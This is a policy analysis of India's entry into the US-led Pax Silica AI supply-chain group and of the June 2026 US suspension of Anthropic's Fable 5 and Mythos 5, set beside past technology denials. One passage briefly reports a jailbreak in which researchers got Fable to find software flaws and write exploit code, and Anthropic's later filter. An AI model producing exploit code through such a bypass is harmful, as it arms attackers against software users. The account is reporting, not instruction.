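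No government has yet asked India to sign an AI treaty that divides states into classes. Such a treaty might let countries that had trained frontier models by a certain year keep developing them, while all others accepted limits and inspections in return for access. Its supporters could defend it on safety grounds, as the NPT's supporters did, because fewer developers would be easier to monitor. But like the NPT, it would have a cut-off date, and if that date fell within the next few years, India would again be classed among the restricted states.

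## Joining the American-led supply-chain group, Pax Silica

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that sorted countries into three tiers and limited the advanced chips that India, in the middle tier, could buy. Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule that May. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and its supply chains, whose members promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the technology. That promise is a political commitment and does not specify how much access India will get.

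### India in the middle tier

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. The remaining countries, well over 100, were in the middle tier, and each could import only a fixed amount of computing power through 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. India shared this tier with Israel, Singapore and Poland, a NATO member, so staying out of alliances cannot fully explain why India was placed there.

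Until then, Indian companies had bought these chips without an American licence. The new limit's effect would have depended on the size of the order. A university laboratory that wanted 300 H100s would hardly have been affected, because each buyer could import about 1,700 a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the national limit.

Yotta, the IndiaAI Mission's largest supplier, would have needed a licence for its 8,192 H100s and 8,192 of the newer B200s. American officials would probably have granted it while India was below its three-year limit. But a B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so Yotta's chips alone would have used slightly more than half of that limit. Once India reached it, officials would normally have refused further licences.

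There were ways around the limit. An Indian company that met American security standards could apply for a special status and buy up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. The Indian government could double the national limit by signing an agreement with Washington. American cloud companies had an easier route, because each could, once approved, place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing in a single middle-tier country. The rule would therefore have favoured American-owned data centres in India over Indian-owned ones. A data centre of 70 or 80 megawatts could hold 50,000 H100s, whereas C. Raja Mohan's *India and the United States* (2026) describes Google's project at Visakhapatnam as "gigawatt-scale".

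Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the US Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it called burdensome for American companies and damaging to relations with second-tier countries. The withdrawal helped all of those countries equally, but it left American officials free to write another rule at any time.

### From absence to the inner group

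Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven signatories to its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India was absent, and most of its exports to the United States still faced the 50 per cent tariff. The first argument in India was about missing out. Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party blamed India's absence on poor relations between Trump and Modi, and said India would have benefited from joining.

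Washington soon changed its mind. In January 2026 the new American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the United States would invite India, and in early February the two governments published the outline of a trade deal. India signed the declaration on 20 February during the AI summit in New Delhi. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that Gor called Pax Silica "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign* quoted S. Krishnan of the electronics and information technology ministry, who spoke instead of "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values".

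On the same day, the two governments issued a bilateral addendum, the AI Opportunity Partnership. India and 34 other countries signed a multilateral version at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported. Thirteen days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. By August, Pax Silica's founding declaration had 25 signatories.

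The group's newest text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, has fewer signatories. Ten countries signed it on 15 November at what Helberg's department called a "founders retreat". They were the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had been outside the group less than a year earlier. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

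### What India signed

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and never uses "shall", the word treaties normally use for what their members must do. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". They use "will" for an action of their own only once, in the clause on access, where they soften it to "will endeavor". The multilateral *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* uses similar language, with "plan to", "aim to" and "aspire to".

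| Subject | Wording | What it means for India |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | A promise to try, without quantities, dates or a definition of a trusted partner |
| Sensitive technology | "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | India keeps its own laws but can expect requests to help enforce American ones |
| Unfair trade | "complementary actions as appropriate" | India decides what is appropriate |
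| Dependence | "reducing excessive dependencies" | An aim that could apply to American suppliers as well as Chinese ones |
| Regulation | "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation" | Support for light rules, but no ban on an Indian AI law |
| AI models | "both open and closed-source models" | Room for open-weight models, provided they are "trusted" |
| Exports | "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" | A possible opening for Indian companies in American sales abroad |

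The first four rows come from the Pax Silica Declaration and the last three from the June statement. All seven are political intentions, so India and the United States could each ignore any of them without breaking international law.

The access clause is the one India most wanted. It covers "the full stack", meaning every layer from minerals and chips to AI models and applications. But the declaration does not state that every signatory is a trusted partner, or specify who decides. In practice the supplier decides, and for advanced chips and models that is usually an American company acting under American law. If Washington blocked an Indian company's order, the company could cite the clause in a complaint but could not use it in court or before an arbitrator.

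The clause on sensitive technology may prove more demanding. The signatories want to protect it from "undue access, influence, or control", and the word "respective" lets each apply its own law. But Indian and American law differ most over Russia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai drug company had shipped more than 1,000 servers containing advanced AI chips to Russia, which was legal under Indian law but violated American rules. Although the promise to cooperate on enforcement is not binding, a government that had made it would find it awkward to do nothing about the next case.

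India may also regret the language on trade. The signatories call for coordination against "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", a standard American and European complaint about China. But in November 2026 Washington accused India of overcapacity to justify its latest proposed tariff.

The February bilateral statement was also vague. In it, the two governments "acknowledge a shared vision for their innovation ecosystems", according to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reported that they also rejected the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems. The June version leaves out the remark about fear, perhaps because European governments with stricter AI laws also signed it. Its signatories support rules that help builders "test,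 deploy, and scale" AI, which is close to what India's own guidelines already recommended.

### From principles to lists

The San Francisco Declaration goes further than the earlier texts by describing what the members want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

The first category is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks, telecommunications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Both definitions are broad. An official could apply the first to an Nvidia chip, a process for refining gallium or the design files held by an engineer in Bengaluru.

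The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. But if the groups agree on lists of specific technologies and untrustworthy buyers, each government will come under pressure to add them to its export rules. India would then have binding domestic rules worked out with Washington, even though it had not signed a binding agreement.

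India has faced similar export limits before. In 2008, it adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines as part of its nuclear exception, and they restricted its exports even though it was not a member. In Pax Silica, India will at least be present when officials draft the lists.

The November text came after the June cut-off, so its signatories had reason to discuss access to AI models. According to the newspaper's summary, they recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and said that diversified supply chains would help countries retain access. There is no sign that they agreed on advance notice, a grace period for existing customers or a right to be consulted before a cut-off, which India had been unable or unwilling to get in February.

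### China, other suppliers and leaving

Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco Declaration names China. This makes it easier for countries that trade heavily with China to sign, and it lets India say that it has joined nothing aimed at its neighbour. China has not accepted this. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the signatories as building "an exclusive small circle". *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the newspaper's Chinese edition, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry also objected to closed groups and to dividing countries by ideology. The group's purpose therefore still causes India some diplomatic difficulty.

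India can still buy from other suppliers. The Pax Silica Declaration has no exclusivity clause, and the San Francisco text contains no new list of prohibited suppliers, as Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out. Indian hospitals can run French or Chinese open-weight models, and Indian refiners can buy Russian oil. The preference for suppliers "committed to fair market practices" discourages Chinese equipment, but India had already kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and restricted Chinese investment for its own reasons.

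The United States has kept at least as much freedom for itself. In December 2025, the month Pax Silica launched, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. CEPA, a research centre in Washington, quotes the policy specialist Pablo Chavez, who summarised the arrangement as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". If the United States asks India to refuse a Chinese customer, Indian officials could reasonably cite the H200 decision.

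The Pax Silica Declaration has no withdrawal clause, so India could leave by announcing that it no longer supported the text, without giving notice or facing an automatic penalty. The 2008 nuclear agreement, by contrast, requires a year's notice, and the IAEA inspections that India accepted under a separate agreement are permanent. The main risk of leaving Pax Silica is that Washington could choose to stop treating India as a trusted partner, which would do more harm if India relied heavily on American chips, cloud services and models by then. India would face this risk even if it had never signed, though signing may encourage Indian companies to buy more from American suppliers.

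### A turning point, a hedge or a loss of autonomy

Mohan, an Indian foreign-policy scholar, calls India's entry "an important turning point" in its technological partnership with the United States. He argues that no other partner can offer India as much computing power and research, and that Washington wants India's engineers, data and market, as well as an alternative to China in minerals and manufacturing. He adds that Trump is "effectively upgrading India" from the middle tier of the 2025 rule.

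The sequence of signatures supports Mohan's view of the direction. India signed four texts in nine months, continued after the June cut-off, and joined the smaller group in November when most members had not. But the texts do not support the claim about an upgrade. Washington withdrew the chip rule for every country in the middle tier nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so signing did not change which chips India could import. Mohan also cites Google's investment in Visakhapatnam and the nearly 2,000 patents that the American chipmaker Micron credits to its Indian engineers since 2019, but both began before Pax Silica existed.

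Konark Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a March commentary for the research centre Carnegie India, welcomed India's decision to join but expected the country to "continue to hedge against any crippling dependence on the United States". He thought that if India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as with Huawei, and not at Washington's request. He also advised American officials to give assurances that they would not arbitrarily withdraw technology that partners had adopted; in June, they withdrew some of it.

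Bhandari's reading fits the texts better, because all of them leave India room to hedge. India's conduct has also matched it so far. In 2026 India chaired BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, discussed closer cooperation on AI with France, and kept buying Russian oil. His point about assurances is even more useful, because it identifies what the access clause lacks. He gives Pax Silica somewhat too much credit when he contrasts its offer of the full stack with the old rule's licensing requirement. The declaration has no such requirement, as he says, but it does not prevent the Commerce Department from introducing one.

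Indians who worry about a loss of autonomy have a different concern, that India could lose its freedom of choice through what it buys, even though the declarations are not binding. Syed Akbaruddin expresses this fear most clearly in his rules against a dominant partner and an outside veto, and Vivek Raghavan shares it when he warns of "technological colonisation". Pax Silica exists partly to sell American technology. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a research centre in Washington, Helberg said the United States had to make sure that "American-led systems are the global default".

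The texts alone do not show a loss of autonomy. They give no one a veto over Indian decisions, and India could cite the language about excessive dependence to justify buying from Mistral or paying for Sarvam's models. But the critics are right that the arrangement encourages reliance on American technology. Companies tend to stay with a default, and most Indian companies will choose whichever model is best and cheapest. India already depended on American chips and models before February 2026, so Pax Silica did not create the problem, but it makes the dependence more respectable and offers little protection against it.

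The critics would have a much stronger case if India dropped a working alternative to remain a trusted partner, as the Emirates did with Chinese technology. Three developments would suggest this: an Indian export rule copied from a Pax Silica list, a refusal to let Indian cloud companies host Chinese open-weight models, or a cut in support for Indian models on the grounds that India was now assured of American ones. None had happened by early December 2026.

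### Is it an alliance?

Pax Silica creates no duty to fight for another member, so it is not the kind of alliance India has always avoided. It is weaker even than India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union, which required the two sides to consult. If China stopped selling India rare-earth magnets, the other members would not be obliged to meet.

Pax Silica's language has sometimes been grander. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* published a version of the declaration at the launch with a paragraph recalling Trump's call to "forge enduring economic alliances". A later copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that paragraph, and it is unclear which version India signed. The difference would have no legal effect, because recalling a president's wish does not create an alliance. In November the signatories called themselves "aligned partners". An Indian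 government of the 1960s, committed to non-alignment, would have refused to sign a text containing that phrase.

India's signature is best classed as hedging, since the texts it signed are non-binding and it remains in groups with China and Russia. But the hedge favours the United States, because India has promised the American side cooperation on export controls and investment screening and has no similar arrangement with Beijing. Krishnan's definition of strategic autonomy in August 2026 included "trusted and verified" supply chains, language borrowed from Pax Silica, which suggests that the government sees no conflict between strategic autonomy and Pax Silica.

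### What India has received so far

India has received very little measurable benefit from joining Pax Silica. None of the texts it has signed reserves chips for it, and the San Francisco Declaration contains no Indian investment allocation or manufacturing contract, as Makhana Mornings observes. The foreign ministry called the February signing a milestone and mentioned "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). Ten months later, India's public AI programme was still renting chips under the same scheme, and officials were more worried about weak demand than about American limits on supply.

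The group's funding is small and uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even if India received all $250 million, the sum would be about a fiftieth of the budget for its own Semicon 2.0 programme.

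The State Department wants to build a system that uses AI to check cargo records and speed trusted shipments through customs. It would start with a pilot in Panama, and Jeffrey Bean of the research centre ORF America writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that India is among the countries planned for the second phase. The department has proposed spending up to $50 million on the pilot and its later expansion. Applications closed on 20 August, but Bureaucracy Times had found no award by mid-November. Faster customs checks could help Indian exporters. Bean adds that tracking shipments in real time could also help enforce export controls on AI chips, so the project would benefit the United States at least as much as India.

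Bean supports Pax Silica, but by August he had found few tangible outcomes, one of which was a training scheme with Stanford University. He thought partners would lose interest unless they saw clear benefits. India may do better as a supplier. Bhandari notes that Indian companies are among the world's ten largest makers of backup power systems and switchgear, which every large data centre needs. India can already make this equipment at scale, and American companies building data centres elsewhere might prefer it to Chinese equipment.

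Washington may be willing to favour India only to a limited degree. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Madrid's Elcano Royal Institute, expects the United States to favour partners that control a bottleneck, have a dominant company or concentrate a critical capability. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, and Japan has materials that chip factories cannot easily replace. India has many chip designers, but they mostly work for American companies. India is valuable to Washington chiefly as a market and a future alternative to China, which gives American officials reason to keep it interested without giving it much at once.

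The political gains are larger. Joining helped repair relations after the tariffs of 2025, though it did not stop the United States from proposing another tariff within days of the San Francisco signing. Joining also made India one of the ten countries that will start defining which technologies are sensitive and which buyers are trustworthy. India can use that position to ask for the notice period that the access clause lacks.

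## What India does when technology is withheld

No Pax Silica text that India has signed, including the November 2026 declaration, commits members to warn each other before withdrawing technology. Foreign governments have withheld technology from India many times. India then built its own supercomputer, rocket stage and navigation satellites, but it also kept buying whatever foreign suppliers would sell. Indian politicians often cite the three projects as proof that denial made the country stronger.

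| | Supercomputers | Cryogenic rocket stage | Satellite navigation | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What India lost | A two-processor Cray, refused by the United States in 1987 | Designs that Russia withdrew under American pressure in 1993 | Possibly the military GPS signal, in 1999 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an American order of June 2026 |
| What it did at once | Bought a slower Cray | Bought finished Russian stages | Used the civilian signal | Used other models and asked for access |
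| What it built | PARAM 8000 | Its own stage | NavIC | No equivalent so far |
| Time taken | 3 years | 20 years | 10 years from approval | – |
| Quality | Fast on paper, hard to program | Good after early failures | Accurate, but short of working satellites | – |
| Imports afterwards | Continued | Continued | GPS never stopped | Fable 5 returned in 19 days, Mythos access came in November |

### The Cray and the PARAM

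In the mid-1980s India asked the United States for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, the two-processor Cray X-MP/24. American officials feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. In 1987 they approved a slower, single-processor model, the X-MP/14, with limits on its use, and India got that machine. The popular story that the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer is therefore wrong.

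In 1988 the government set up C-DAC, the computing centre that is now a partner in the Emirati supercomputer project. It gave C-DAC three years and about ₹30 crore to build an Indian machine, and C-DAC met the deadline. The PARAM 8000 of 1991 linked as many as 256 small processors and had a theoretical top speed of about a billion calculations a second, roughly four times that of the weather office's Cray. In practice the advantage was usually smaller, because programmers had to rewrite their software to divide each calculation among many processors, and some calculations are hard to divide efficiently.

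C-DAC bought the processors from Inmos, a British chipmaker, and the project succeeded partly because nobody stopped the sale. India had learned to design the machine but not to make the chips, and Sarvam is in the same position today.

PARAM may have helped persuade Washington to relax its controls, as Indian accounts often claim, but Washington had approved the first Cray before PARAM existed, and in the 1990s it loosened its limits for many countries as ordinary processors got faster. India also kept buying foreign supercomputers. In 2018 its weather agencies opened the country's two fastest supercomputers, both Crays, and their successors in 2024 came from a French company.

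### The rocket stage that took twenty years

A cryogenic rocket stage burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen to give a heavy satellite the last push towards its orbit. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy two of these stages from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more.

The United States argued that this would break an international understanding on missile exports, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies. Indian scientists replied that a rocket makes a poor weapon if its fuel must be loaded at extremely low temperatures. Some suspected a commercial motive, since an American company had bid for the same contract. Russia, which needed American goodwill, gave way in July 1993. It kept the technology and eventually sold India seven finished stages.

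ISRO started its own project in 1994. Russian stages flew on six Indian launches between 2001 and 2010, two of which failed outright. The first Indian stage also failed, in April 2010. A fuel leak elsewhere in the rocket stopped another attempt in August 2013, and the Indian stage first flew successfully on 5 January 2014.

American pressure was only one cause of the delay. The engineering was difficult, and in 1994 police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic work, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. India also had more help than is commonly believed. Its engine closely follows the Russian design, which ISRO's engineers had begun to study before the transfer stopped.

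India's cryogenic stage is now good enough for NASA to rely on. In July 2025 an Indian rocket used it to launch NISAR, a radar satellite that India and the United States had built together. ISRO has also developed a larger cryogenic engine of its own design, which first reached orbit in 2017. But India still pays foreign companies to launch some of its heaviest satellites, including the 4.7-tonne GSAT-N2, which SpaceX launched in November 2024.

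### Kargil and the GPS story

In May 1999 Indian forces discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. According to the usual account, India asked the United States for GPS data on the area, Washington refused, and India decided to build its own satellite navigation system.

GPS satellites broadcast timing signals, which a receiver uses to calculate its own position. That account is wrong because the satellites hold no regional data that Washington could hand over or keep back. Anyone with a receiver could use the civilian signal in 1999, and some Indian pilots flew night bombing raids over Kargil with commercial GPS receivers in their cockpits.

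India may instead have asked the United States for the encrypted, more precise GPS signal, which was reserved for US forces and some allies, and been refused. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate worldwide, by as much as 100 metres. But people who tell the story of a refusal seldom name the officials involved or give a date, so it is better treated as unproven.

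India had good reason to want its own navigation satellites anyway. When President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, he announced that the United States could now deny the signals to a particular region if US security required it. The Indian government approved a regional system in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war, and had launched seven satellites by April 2016. The system, now called NavIC, covers India and about 1,500 kilometres around it.

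NavIC has since declined. All three imported atomic clocks on the first satellite failed. Navigation satellites need these clocks to keep exact time. A replacement satellite was lost at launch in 2017, and another satellite got stuck in the wrong orbit in January 2025. That July, the government told Parliament that only four of the 11 satellites launched still provided positions. A receiver normally needs four, so NavIC had no spare. ISRO now makes its own atomic clocks, but most Indians still depend on GPS and other foreign systems.

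### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order covering both models. Bloomberg Government reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it announced that evening that it was switching both models off for everyone.

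The US government cited national security. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, described the issue as a safety problem that Anthropic should fix. InfoQ (2026) quotes his hope that the control would then be lifted "as soon as possible".

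According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and argued that the method exposed no dangerous ability unique to Mythos. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it reports that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

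The US government restored access in stages, first letting a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July.

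India was not the target of this order, and an alliance would not have exempted it, because British and Japanese users lost the models too. Americans also lost them, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. A future order may not affect Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers install such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and would be under less pressure to relent.

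### India was already negotiating

India had been seeking access to Mythos for weeks before the suspension. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had alarmed Indian officials in April because it could find flaws for attackers as well as defenders. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman said the electronics ministry was talking to Washington, Anthropic and companies already testing the model, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. In May, Business Today (2026) reported that India had also asked Anthropic to host its models in the country.

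Officials did not wait for an answer before testing sensitive financial and government software. The tests were under way by late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). The companies taking part included TCS and Infosys, whose Finacle software many banks use.

India got a little of the access it wanted in early June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security standards. Fewer than ten were Indian, from both government and business, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, and nobody disclosed their names. They received Mythos Preview, which the June order did not cover.

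Access to Mythos 5 was harder to get. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in early July that Washington had lifted its export restrictions on Fable 5 but kept those on Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter contradicts this, since it removed the licence requirement for both. Indian organisations still could not simply sign up, because Anthropic was choosing which foreign partners to admit in coordination with the US government.

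### The test site and its substitutes

CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, set up an isolated test site, or "war room", where it used AI models other than Mythos to look for and fix software flaws. In July, Krishnan, of the electronics ministry, called this a "dry run" for the day India got Mythos, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He also wanted government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity, Gupta reported.

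Krishnan's best-known claim about the substitutes has been reported in two ways. Gupta quotes him as saying that they were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), covering the same conference, reported that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. The difference matters because a team could complete two-thirds of its planned tests and still miss every flaw that only the strongest model would find. Neither report explains how officials arrived at the figure, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

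Anthropic's tests partly support the claim for routine work. Older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. But Anthropic also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so the third of the flaws that India could not match may include the most important ones.

The reports do not name the substitutes either. Gupta calls them "alternative frontier AI models", so they were probably foreign. If so, CERT-In had reduced India's dependence on Anthropic without reducing its dependence on other countries. That was still useful, because an order against one company would not have stopped the work.

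In early November, CERT-In got access to Mythos. Ministry officials told the Press Trust of India that the agency would "slowly route" material to the model because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The officials did not specify whether this was Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, or describe any guarantee that the access would last.

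### The argument over an Indian alternative

The suspension set off a public argument in India within hours. Stan reported calls to adopt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, besides the proposed fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller Indian and Chinese models. "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" he asked, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*.

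Vembu favoured more Indian research but opposed a state-funded race to the frontier. He estimated that joining the race would cost $100 billion or more, and pointed out that India could not get enough GPUs even with the money. He thought tens of billions of dollars of public money could be far better spent elsewhere. Nilekani and Chandrasekaran also preferred to concentrate on applications, so supporters of the fund faced doubts from some of the country's most successful technology executives.

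Gupta reported that some companies were considering switching to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run more cheaply on Indian machines. Companies that switched might not return soon, because they would have to repeat their performance tests and obtain regulatory certification again. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, warned that the US government might interpret widespread use of Chinese models as a political signal.

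Anthropic still kept expanding in India. In August it hired an executive to persuade Indian companies to adopt its AI more widely, its third senior appointment there in seven months, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. It was also serving models from Amazon's data centres in India. Local hosting met part of the government's request and suits banks that must keep payment data in the country, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

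### What India had decided by December

Several measures that newspapers presented as responses to the suspension predated it. Business Today (2026) linked government support for 12 model-building projects to the suspension. But *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026) reported in February that the government had already shortlisted 12 teams. The electronics minister also promised a second AI mission that month, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026).

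| Measure | Before the suspension | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian models | 12 teams shortlisted | 20 proposals selected |
| Second AI mission | Announced in February | No approval reported |
| More GPUs | 20,000 announced in February | Government preparing a tender for 10,000 in October |
| Domestic infrastructure strategy | – | Review ordered, but no budget reported |
| ₹500 billion annual fund | – | Proposed in the public debate, no adoption reported |
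| Semicon 2.0 | Announced in February's budget speech | Approved on 15 July |
| Access to Mythos | Fewer than ten Indian organisations | CERT-In has access too |
| Promise of notice before a cut-off | None | None |

The clearest new step was a review of India's AI strategy, which was a serious response but did not itself provide models or chips. Kumar reported on 15 June that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy body, to find the gaps and recommend how to fill them. The government could then expand the IndiaAI Mission or start another programme, and it wanted more data centres in India.

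The suspension may have helped prompt the eight model proposals added since February, though the mission had been selecting teams in stages since 2025. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* also mentions an order for a 1.1-exaflop AI computer. If its speed is measured the same way as the Emirati machine's, it would match about 550 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of the mission's existing pool.

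The government justified the chip programme partly by citing national security and resilient supply chains, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). But the finance minister had announced the programme four months before the suspension.

The closer cooperation with France that Kapoor reported in June does not appear to have produced a replacement for Mythos.

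India's best result was therefore access it had already sought before June. The government had not obtained a right to that access, although Indians outside government had suggested how to ask for one. Nikhil Narendran of the law firm Trilegal told Gupta that India should demand the treatment given to allies, or at least a transparent system for trusted partners based on Pax Silica. Bindra also wanted published tiers of eligibility, because case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. Their proposal risks putting India in the middle tier again, as the chip rule of January 2025 did.

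### Building and bargaining together

When a technology is withheld, India has usually developed its own while negotiating for foreign supplies. It ran an American Cray supercomputer while C-DAC developed PARAM, and flew Russian rocket stages while ISRO worked on its own. When American fuel for the Tarapur nuclear plant stopped, India negotiated for French fuel and continued its own reactor programme. In 2026 CERT-In prepared for Mythos by practising on other models. That August, Krishnan called for domestic capability, several suppliers and trusted partners, an approach India already followed.

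Buying technology abroad often made it possible for India to build its own. The Russian stages let ISRO learn to fly its new rocket before its own engine was ready, and studying Russian designs shortened the work. British processors let C-DAC build a supercomputer in three years. Indians now celebrate these machines as proof of self-reliance, but they would have been harder to build if the government had refused all foreign help on principle.

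It is less clear that building helps India bargain. Washington may take a country more seriously if it has an alternative, and PARAM's admirers believe this happened with supercomputers. The Mythos case offers little support for this. Organisations in Belgium and New Zealand joined Glasswing in the same expansion as Indian ones, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to satisfy India, reportedly its second-largest market. CERT-In's test site may have reassured the company that the agency could handle the model safely, but no published evidence shows that it changed the decision.

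Bargaining can also weaken the case for building domestic technology if it restores access quickly. ISRO persisted for twenty years partly because nobody would sell it the technology. Fable 5 was available again after 19 days, and a finance ministry would find it hard to justify spending ₹500 billion a year to insure against such a short interruption. The quick settlement may be one reason the fund made no progress, although cost and the shortage of GPUs would have been obstacles anyway.

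### The failures people do not retell

Indians remember PARAM and the cryogenic stage because both eventually worked. The American sanctions of 1998 also grounded many of the Indian navy's Sea King helicopters by cutting off spare parts. India built no well-known replacement, and in 2020 it ordered 24 new naval helicopters from the United States.

The Kaveri jet engine is another useful comparison, although India began it by choice rather than in response to a sudden ban. The government approved the engine in 1989 for the planned Tejas fighter. Foreign manufacturers guard the metals and cooling methods that let turbine blades survive extreme heat, and Indian engineers did not master them in time. In 2008 the government separated the engine from the fighter programme. The Tejas flies on American engines, and in November 2025 its manufacturer ordered 113 more.

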